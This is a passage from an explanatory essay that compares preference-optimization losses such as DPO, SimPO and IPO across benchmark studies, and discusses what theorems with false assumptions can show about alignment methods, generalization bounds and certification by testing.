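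Li also tested the 1.5B models on the harder MATH problems. The spread between five methods was 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the trained models were within 0.47 points of each other. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used in training.

That conclusion goes too far, because none of these models were trained on MATH. On the general benchmarks, no method changed the starting model's average by more than 0.3 points. If training hardly changes performance on a task, we can't use that task to tell which loss trains better. The reported reversal of rankings on MATH is weak evidence too, since with 5,000 problems the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points.

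The other serious limit is the choice of settings. Li says that each variant used its published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, a γ/β ratio of 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of 0.5 from SimPO's developers, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses that ratio, with β = 2 and γ = 1.

The ratio γ/β is the gap in average log-probability, a_w − a_l, at which a pair reaches the margin. At the recommended ratio, the preferred response's tokens must on average be e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times as likely as the rejected one's. At a ratio of 5, they must be 148 times as likely, which almost no pair of fluent answers could achieve. The weight on a pair's gradient is σ(γ − β·(a_w − a_l)). As the gap grows from 0 to 1, this weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with β = 2 and γ = 1, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with OXRL's values. Training with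 OXRL's values therefore gives pairs that the model already separates well almost as much weight as pairs it doesn't separate.

SimPO scored highest at 7B with the same values, so they can't be the whole explanation. Still, the only significant result among the 20 methods may reflect an unusual setting.

### What tuned comparisons find

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight losses before comparing them, generally trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The best β ranged from 0.5 to 20 for SimPO and from 0.003 to 0.1 for DPO. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, it was 20 for SimPO and 0.1 for DPO. If those values also suit OXRL's data, OXRL's shared β of 0.1 was about right for DPO and 200 times too small for SimPO.

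With tuning, SimPO's large deficit disappeared. It averaged 28.9% on the Qwen2.5-7B mathematics tests, against 30.2% for DPO. AlphaPO, which came second to last in OXRL, reached 29.5%. On a summarization task, tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. After tuning, all eight methods had win rates between 87.2% and 92.6% on that task.

One difference remained, between pairwise and pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend on the gap between the scores of the two responses. Pointwise losses separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

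| Method | Type | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 30.8% |

Every pairwise method beats every pointwise one in both columns. If the rankings were random, the four pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places in each column, since there are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B, but with smaller Llama and Qwen models the two groups overlapped. This is decent evidence of a real difference, and the mathematics results don't depend on an AI judge.

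Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of the network's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't help rank its responses. The DPO derivation points to a related problem. The Z term cancels only when one implicit reward is subtracted from another, so the theory determines their difference but not the sign of either. As in the three-response example, the ideal policy may make a preferred response less likely, whereas a pointwise loss would push its probability up. This can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO and ORPO have no reference policy and still do well.

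The order of training stages mattered more than most choices of loss. ORPO's original version combines supervised and preference training in a single stage. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into an earlier stage, the win rate rose to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Two studies of "ORPO" may therefore be testing quite different procedures.

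The comparison with the most runs also shows large differences. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) report more than 3,500 runs on what they count as 17 algorithms. They trained models with 2 billion weights, gave each algorithm the same computing budget, and tried three values for each of three settings. They then used a larger reward model to compare the best configurations with the starting model, with 200 prompts per comparison.

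| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |

DPO and IPO tie on summarization but differ by 18 points on the other task, nearly four times the standard error for 200 prompts. The paper lists IPO among its "consistently top-performing" algorithms, although IPO's 51% is barely better than no training. The comparison used an online version of DPO, so these figures don't separate the effect of the loss function from that of the data source.

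The judge is also a concern, because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at only 70%. If its errors were random, no model's expected score could exceed 70%, yet GRPO scored 75%. Either the judge is more accurate on these pairs than on average, or its errors favor the trained models.

The survey by Liu and colleagues compares nine preference methods on six benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. ORPO clearly led on a Mistral base model, averaging 31.6% against 26.8% for DPO, though more than half of that lead came from one instruction-following test. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, ORPO came last, at 32.6% against DPO's 34.2%, and no method beat the starting model's 34.9%. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO also had the best average on the Llama base model, but SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO all score higher in their table. The results have no error bars, so the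 smaller gaps are hard to interpret.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that DPO was also more stable and performed better than its variants on a narrower task, adapting text to individual users.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) kept DPO fixed and changed only the dataset. Across five public datasets, the average score of a Llama 3.1 8B model ranged from 50.2% to 54.0%. In the survey, the nine methods ranged from 31.7% to 35.1% on a Llama base model of about the same size. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of dataset seems to matter about as much as the choice of loss. In four of the datasets, a reward model disagreed with the recorded preference in 20 to 30% of pairs, and errors of that kind could easily hide a small gain from a better loss.

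### Why a sound repair might not show

A real flaw in a method may rarely appear under ordinary settings. IPO's finite target matters when training continues long enough for DPO to overfit individual labels, but OXRL's settings seem to imply only about 150 updates per run. If OXRL's preferences follow answer correctness, they also contain no cycles for SPPO to handle. In the summarization runs with χPO, DPO fell behind only with a small β or long training. A test with a larger β and shorter training would have found no difference, which would have been correct for those settings.

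An implementation may also leave out a method's theoretical fix. OXRL applies SPPO's loss to a fixed set of pairs, without the repeated self-play that SPPO's convergence theorem describes. The training loss diverged to 84, yet SPPO came third. CISPO's failure looks like a setup fault as well, since the code clipped 73 to 85% of its updates and returned an invalid number for the KL divergence. In the runs by Spangher and colleagues, the best setting for IPO on two of three tasks was β = 0. That would make the target 1/(2β) in the published loss infinite, so their code must use β differently. A separate KL penalty remained, but the finite target that motivates IPO apparently did not constrain the policy.

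Finally, the benchmark may not measure what the theorem bounds. Many of these theorems concern the objective J, the distance from the reference policy, or the probability of a preferred response. GSM8K accuracy is scored on answers generated by taking the most probable token at each step, so it can stay the same while all of these change. Li reports accuracy and training loss for the 20 methods, but not how far each policy moved or whether preferred responses became less likely. DPOP may have placed high because likelihood displacement was hurting DPO, or because almost any push toward supervised training helps at 1.5B, where SFT beat all the offline preference methods in the main comparison.

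Recording the probability of the preferred responses under both DPO and DPOP would help distinguish these explanations. If that probability hardly falls under DPO, the flaw was absent. If it falls just as much under DPOP, the repair failed. If DPOP prevents the fall and accuracy stays the same, the flaw didn't matter for this benchmark. In the earlier experiment on refusals, which measured the affected behavior directly, DPO did a lot of harm, and removing the pairs that the theory identified as harmful helped a lot.

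## What can be learned from a theorem whose assumptions are false?

A theorem with false assumptions can still lead to a good algorithm, predict a trend correctly or show that a method can fail, but it can't on its own certify how a deployed system will behave. Much of the argument over theory in machine learning comes from not distinguishing these uses.

### Mathiness and its defenders

The classic complaint is that theorems lend authority to methods they don't describe. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) borrows the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without explaining how they relate. The mathematics makes weak arguments look stronger, and vague definitions hide problems in the mathematics. One form is the "spurious theorem", which makes empirical results look authoritative without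 supporting the paper's main claims.

Lipton and Steinhardt's most prominent example is the paper that introduced Adam, an optimizer for neural networks. It includes a convergence theorem for convex losses, but neural network losses aren't convex, and other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. The theorem therefore wasn't a good reason to trust Adam, yet Adam and its variant AdamW became the usual choice for training language models. Lipton and Steinhardt partly blame peer review. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because equations tend to convince reviewers.

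Publication rules don't necessarily help. *STRABLE* (2026), a paper about a benchmark for tabular data, reproduces a checklist with a theory item, where authors confirm that they have stated all their assumptions and given complete, correct proofs. A paper can satisfy this item even if its experiments violate every assumption.

A second complaint is that theorems about idealized limits rarely imply anything measurable about real models, so often no experiment can count against them. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) calls this the "transfer gap".

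The best defense of such theorems is that physics also derives useful results from false assumptions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, yet it accurately describes real volumes of gas. Their comparable examples from deep learning include a rule for scaling the learning rate with a network's width, which lets developers tune the rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The derivation assumes infinite width. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths, but developers can check that the rule works.

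This defense covers less of the alignment literature than it might seem to. Simon and colleagues want theories that accurately predict average behavior, and they contrast these with rigorous worst-case bounds. Most guarantees for preference optimization and guidance are worst-case bounds or statements about an ideal optimum. The ideal gas law gained acceptance through measurements, but few of these guarantees have been tested in a comparable way. Simon and colleagues also concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

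One advantage of theorems about idealized settings is that they are harder than experiments to adjust toward a preferred result. Diaz-Rodriguez reports this view and replies that a targeted experiment can be just as rigorous if the researcher clearly states the expected pattern and includes a control in which that pattern should not appear.

### Simplifications that can be undone

Every science simplifies, so it isn't enough to say that an assumption is false. *Galilean Idealization* (McMullin, 1985) describes simplifications that physicists can later undo. They leave out a complication such as air resistance, solve the easier problem, and then add it back to get a better prediction. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) distinguishes these simplifications from minimal models, which keep only the factors that matter most and which nobody plans to complete.

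Cartwright was more skeptical. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she argued that fundamental laws are true of the objects in physicists' models, while real objects are subject to many causes at once. She later used the example of a banknote blown around a city square by the wind. Mechanics has no usable model of where the banknote will land, and its success with falling cannonballs is no reason to think it has one.

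McMullin's account suggests testing an alignment theorem by replacing an exact assumption with one that holds up to an error ε, then checking whether the result smoothly approaches the original conclusion as ε shrinks. The assumption of a perfect scorer passes because the regret bounds for best-of-N sampling include the scorer's error as a term. The Bradley–Terry assumption also passes, because the excess loss that Wills and colleagues derive shrinks with their measure of how far preferences depart from the assumption.

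Other simplifying assumptions are essential to the result, so carrying out the procedure more exactly doesn't make the guarantee apply. The standard self-play theorem covers the mixture of policies from all rounds, and more exact updates don't extend it to the last policy. Similarly, guided diffusion doesn't sample from its stated target distribution, even with perfect networks.

An assumption can also hold in principle but fail at realistic sizes. In the token-by-token example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a small error in the value function does little harm to a short response but ruins a long one.

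Deep learning theory has a well-known example of an essential simplification. If a network becomes infinitely wide under the usual scaling, its internal features stop changing during training, and its behavior becomes simple enough to calculate. But learning features is much of what real networks do. Simon and colleagues conclude that this is probably the wrong limit to study, and prefer another infinite-width limit in which features do change. The two limits are equally unrealistic about width, so realism about width doesn't determine which is more useful.

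### Deriving algorithms and predicting trends

False assumptions do the least harm when a theorem is used to suggest an algorithm. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) describes how this is usually done. A researcher proves an upper bound on the error of a family of algorithms, then picks the member with the smallest bound. AdaGrad, the forerunner of Adam, came about this way, under an assumption of convexity. DPO was similarly derived from the formula for the tilted distribution. Experiments can then show whether the algorithm works, but the derivation doesn't establish why it works, so a good benchmark score isn't evidence for the theory that suggested the algorithm.

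A theory must do more to predict a trend. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers turn each theoretical idea into a "signature", a measurable pattern that a real model should show if the idea is right. Researchers would state where they expect the pattern to appear and where they expect it to weaken or vanish, then design an experiment to look for it. Some noise is acceptable because the aim is to detect the predicted shape, not to confirm an exact law.

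The theory of DPO as a misspecified estimator can be tested, because it implies that the optimum depends on how often the data compare each pair. A researcher could collect many independent labels for every pair in a small dataset, then change only how often each pair appears in training. The theory predicts that the trained policy's preferences will shift, whereas they should stay about the same if the network can express the true reward.

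A theory can also predict the direction of an effect but get its size wrong. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) tested a formula for the best learning rate, derived under assumptions about gradient noise and the shape of the loss. The formula gave about 4, while a practical value was 0.1.

When a prediction fails, a theorist can always add a condition that excludes the case where it failed. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in objecting to such conditions, because they restore agreement with one experiment but yield no new predictions to test.

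### Why counterexamples keep their force

A theorem's guarantee covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions. Real training usually satisfies only weaker assumptions, which allow all of those situations and others. The guarantee doesn't cover the additional situations. A counterexample is a single situation that satisfies the theorem's assumptions but in which the method fails. The weaker assumptions allow that situation too, so they can't guarantee that the method works either.

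In the one-weight example from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO lowers the probability of the best response even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Enough data and careful optimization are therefore not always sufficient for DPO to improve on the reference policy. A guarantee of improvement needs another condition, such as balanced data or a network that can express the true reward.

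In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a limitation of many generalization bounds, which are upper limits on a network's error on new data. The bounds in question use only the training data and the trained network. But two tasks can agree on every training example and disagree everywhere else. A network trained on those examples may do well on one task and badly on the other. Any such bound gives the same number for both tasks, so it can't be close to the true error on both.

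The precise result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way. If the training set is at most half that size, any estimate of the true error based on the training data and the trained network must sometimes be off by about 1/8 or more. This happens for at least 49% of the combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution that the result covers.

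A counterexample shows only that failure is possible, not that it is common. Real images and texts aren't arbitrary tasks, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for bounds that apply to particular kinds of data and particular algorithms.

The argument also doesn't hold if the idealization itself causes the failure. With one label per pair, perfect optimization drives DPO's probability ratios to infinity. Developers stop training long before that, so the counterexample doesn't cover real runs. Unlimited data and perfect scorers normally make the problem easier, but perfect optimization makes it harder here.

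Finally, whether a method fails depends on how success is measured. Best-of-N is still suboptimal when measured by average reward, so Sriraman and Block go too far in suggesting that its suboptimality is an artifact of the assumptions used to prove it.

### Certifying a deployed system

False assumptions matter most when a theorem is used as a certificate, because a certificate has to cover the system people will actually use. One false assumption voids it, unless the theorem includes an error term and someone has measured the error. The "almost surely safe" guarantee for InferenceGuard does not cover the program, which replaces the ideal policy with a learned critic and a beam search.

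The alternative is to test the finished system. If 3,000 independent test prompts produce no harmful response, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This calculation requires no assumptions about the model's training or architecture, but it does assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false if someone is trying to break the system. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure.

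Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that such tests have a drawback as a form of theory. A test gives a sharp estimate for one trained network but does not predict what will happen if the developer changes the data or the architecture, so theory would still be useful even if testing took few resources.

### How well has theory predicted results?

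The largest test of this kind concerns generalization bounds. Under a typical bound, the gap between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data is at most some measure of the network's complexity. The bounds are usually far too loose to give a useful estimate of the gap. Their defenders have replied that networks with higher measured complexity may still have larger gaps, as the bounds suggest.

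In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this on more than 10,000 image classifiers and about 40 measures. For the main results, they varied seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, with three values for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, nearly all of which they trained to the same training loss. They ranked the networks by each measure and by actual generalization gap, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

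| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, only depth varied |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from spectral norms of the layers | −0.54 | −0.91 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Actual gap with noise added | 0.71 | 0.72 |

For comparison, the last row shows how well an observer who knew every gap with an error of about two percentage points would do. The spectral bound ordered only 23% of pairs correctly, much worse than guessing. The best measure in the table, sharpness, is based on how far the weights can move before the training error rises, and it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly.

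The guarantee for χPO contains log|Π|, which grows with the number of weights, so it becomes weaker for larger networks. In these experiments, however, larger networks generalized better. Small image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models, but a bound of this form could easily become weaker as generalization improves.

Dziugaite and colleagues object that an average can hide complete failures. They ran thousands of new experiments and compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. They scored each measure by its worst result across the different kinds of change, rather than by its average. By that standard, no measure beat a coin flip, because each one predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of settings.

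That is a severe standard, and the ideal gas law would fail it too if the tests included gas about to condense. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory has a limited scope. Their more informative results come from changing one setting at a time. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them were poor at predicting the effects of width and depth. Someone using one of these bounds could therefore trust it somewhat for changes in training data and hardly at all for changes in width or depth.

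Even a measure that does well on average can be sensitive to small changes in training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, computed the path norm for an image classifier trained on datasets of increasing size. With one optimizer, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it rose to between 100,000 and a million and then fell by a factor of 10,000. Test error barely differed across the three setups.

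A less realistic measure did better. It ignores the training process and measures how likely random weights are to fit the training data. Zhang and Louis found that it correctly ranked three datasets by difficulty and tracked how error fell with more data. Its success is limited because it can't represent feature learning, but it again shows that a measure can predict well despite unrealistic assumptions.

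The clearest success comes from optimization theory. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied two common learning-rate schedules. One lowers the rate along a cosine curve, and the other keeps it constant and then reduces it quickly to zero. They calculated an error bound for each schedule, assuming a convex loss and plain stochastic gradient descent, and compared the bounds with the loss curves of language models trained with AdamW.

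The shapes matched closely, including a sudden drop in loss when the second schedule starts lowering the learning rate. The bound also gave a best learning rate about twice as high for the cosine schedule as for the other, as in earlier experiments. Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose learning rates for models with 124 and 210 million weights and got noticeably better results. The choice of theorem mattered, because a more standard bound, on the best point so far instead of the last one, didn't resemble the real curves.

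It isn't clear why this works. Tran and colleagues measured whether a central inequality in convex proofs held during training. Their "convexity ratio" divides the sum that these proofs bound by the total excess loss. If the ratio is at least some positive number K, the usual guarantee still holds but is weaker by a factor of 1/K. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on a small image task and above 0.1 for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it was negative, so the argument fails.

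They also found that GPT-2's loss was, on average, convex between consecutive steps. A local property like this may be enough to derive the schedule predictions, but nobody has proved it. For now, the agreement is a valuable empirical regularity that researchers found with the help of a theorem, but it gives little assurance about models or schedules unlike those tested.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that correct predictions about unseen data are the main way to judge a theory, and that AI researchers rarely make any before training a model. Alignment papers could make such predictions with little extra work by stating, before a run, the value of β or the number of rounds at which the theory predicts a method will fail.

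### Measuring the gap for one method

The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the exact procedure on a problem small enough to allow it. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and responses five tokens long, there are only 100,000 possible responses, so a computer can calculate Z and the tilted distribution exactly. Researchers can then add the practical shortcuts one at a time and see how far each moves the result. They should also repeat the test with longer responses, since some errors only become serious with length. Where the ideal has a formula, they can compare a full-sized model against that formula, as Chen and colleagues did for ranking accuracy.

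For larger problems, it is possible to bound the KL divergence between a sampler q and its target π*. Define the weight of a response as

w(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/q(y).

The two divergences are then

KL(q‖π*) = log Z − E_q[log w] and KL(π*‖q) = E_π*[log w] − log Z.

KL(q‖π*) is large if the sampler q produces responses that the target π* rarely gives, and KL(π*‖q) is large if the sampler misses responses that the target favors. Computing either one requires log Z, where Z is the target's normalizing constant. If we draw several responses from q, average their importance weights and take the logarithm, the result underestimates log Z on average. If we replace one of the draws with an exact sample from π*, the result overestimates it on average, so log Z lies between the two expected values.

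With long text, these bounds are usually far apart. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) tightens them by weighting and copying partial responses as they grow, guided by learned value functions called twists. The exact sample from π* is difficult to get, except when the target is text that leads to a given ending. In that case, the researcher draws a whole text from the reference policy and uses its last words as the ending, which makes the rest an exact sample. For other targets, rejection sampling may provide a few samples if the responses are short.

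The three-response example shows why both directions of the KL divergence matter. Suppose a sampler q considers only the two responses most likely under the reference policy and draws them in proportion to the tilted distribution π* = (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), so their probabilities become 0.42 and 0.58. KL(q‖π*) is 0.42, which looks tolerable, but KL(π*‖q) is infinite because the sampler never produces the best response.

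Effective sample size is easier to compute. For N weighted draws, it is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. If the draws come from the reference policy, the effective sample size divided by N tends to 1/C as N grows, where C is the coverage coefficient of the tilted distribution. In the example, this share is 56% at β = 1 and 10% at β = 0.1. A low share is therefore a sign that good responses are rare under the reference policy.

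We can conclude much less from a high effective sample size than from a low one. The truncated sampler gives both its responses a weight of 1.42, so its effective sample size is 100% even though it misses a third of the target. Likewise, if one response in a million is excellent, the weights look even until the sampler draws one.

Researchers can also test the assumptions themselves. Tran and colleagues advise measuring the quantity that appears in the proof, since a proof can succeed even if the global assumption behind it is false. For preferences, researchers could collect enough labels on triples of responses to see whether their log-odds add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires. To test whether a network can express the target, a developer could invent a reward, generate plenty of labels from it, train on them and see how closely the implicit reward matches the invented one. A poor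 match might also come from poor optimization, so the developer would also need to check the training loss.

Some conditions are harder to verify than they look. Yang and colleagues state that developers can check their equivalence guarantee from training diagnostics alone, using the gap between the loss reached and the lowest loss the network could reach. But training records contain only the loss reached, and nobody knows the lowest reachable loss for a large network.

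The easiest check is to score the same responses by average reward, win rate, KL divergence and J, which requires no further training. If the ranking of two methods reverses, as it does in theory for best-of-N and its pessimistic alternative, the result depends on what the user values. Reporting the quantity that the theorem bounds next to the benchmark score would also let readers see whether the two move together.

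### Questions for a reader

1. Is the theorem there to derive the method, predict a trend, prove a failure or certify a result?
2. Which assumptions do the experiments violate, and does the conclusion weaken gradually or collapse without them?
3. What number does the bound give with the experiment's own values of β, N and the amount of data?
4. What result would have counted against the theory, and did anyone look for it?
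5. Does any experiment remove only the feature that the theorem credits for the improvement?
6. Would another reasonable metric change the ranking?
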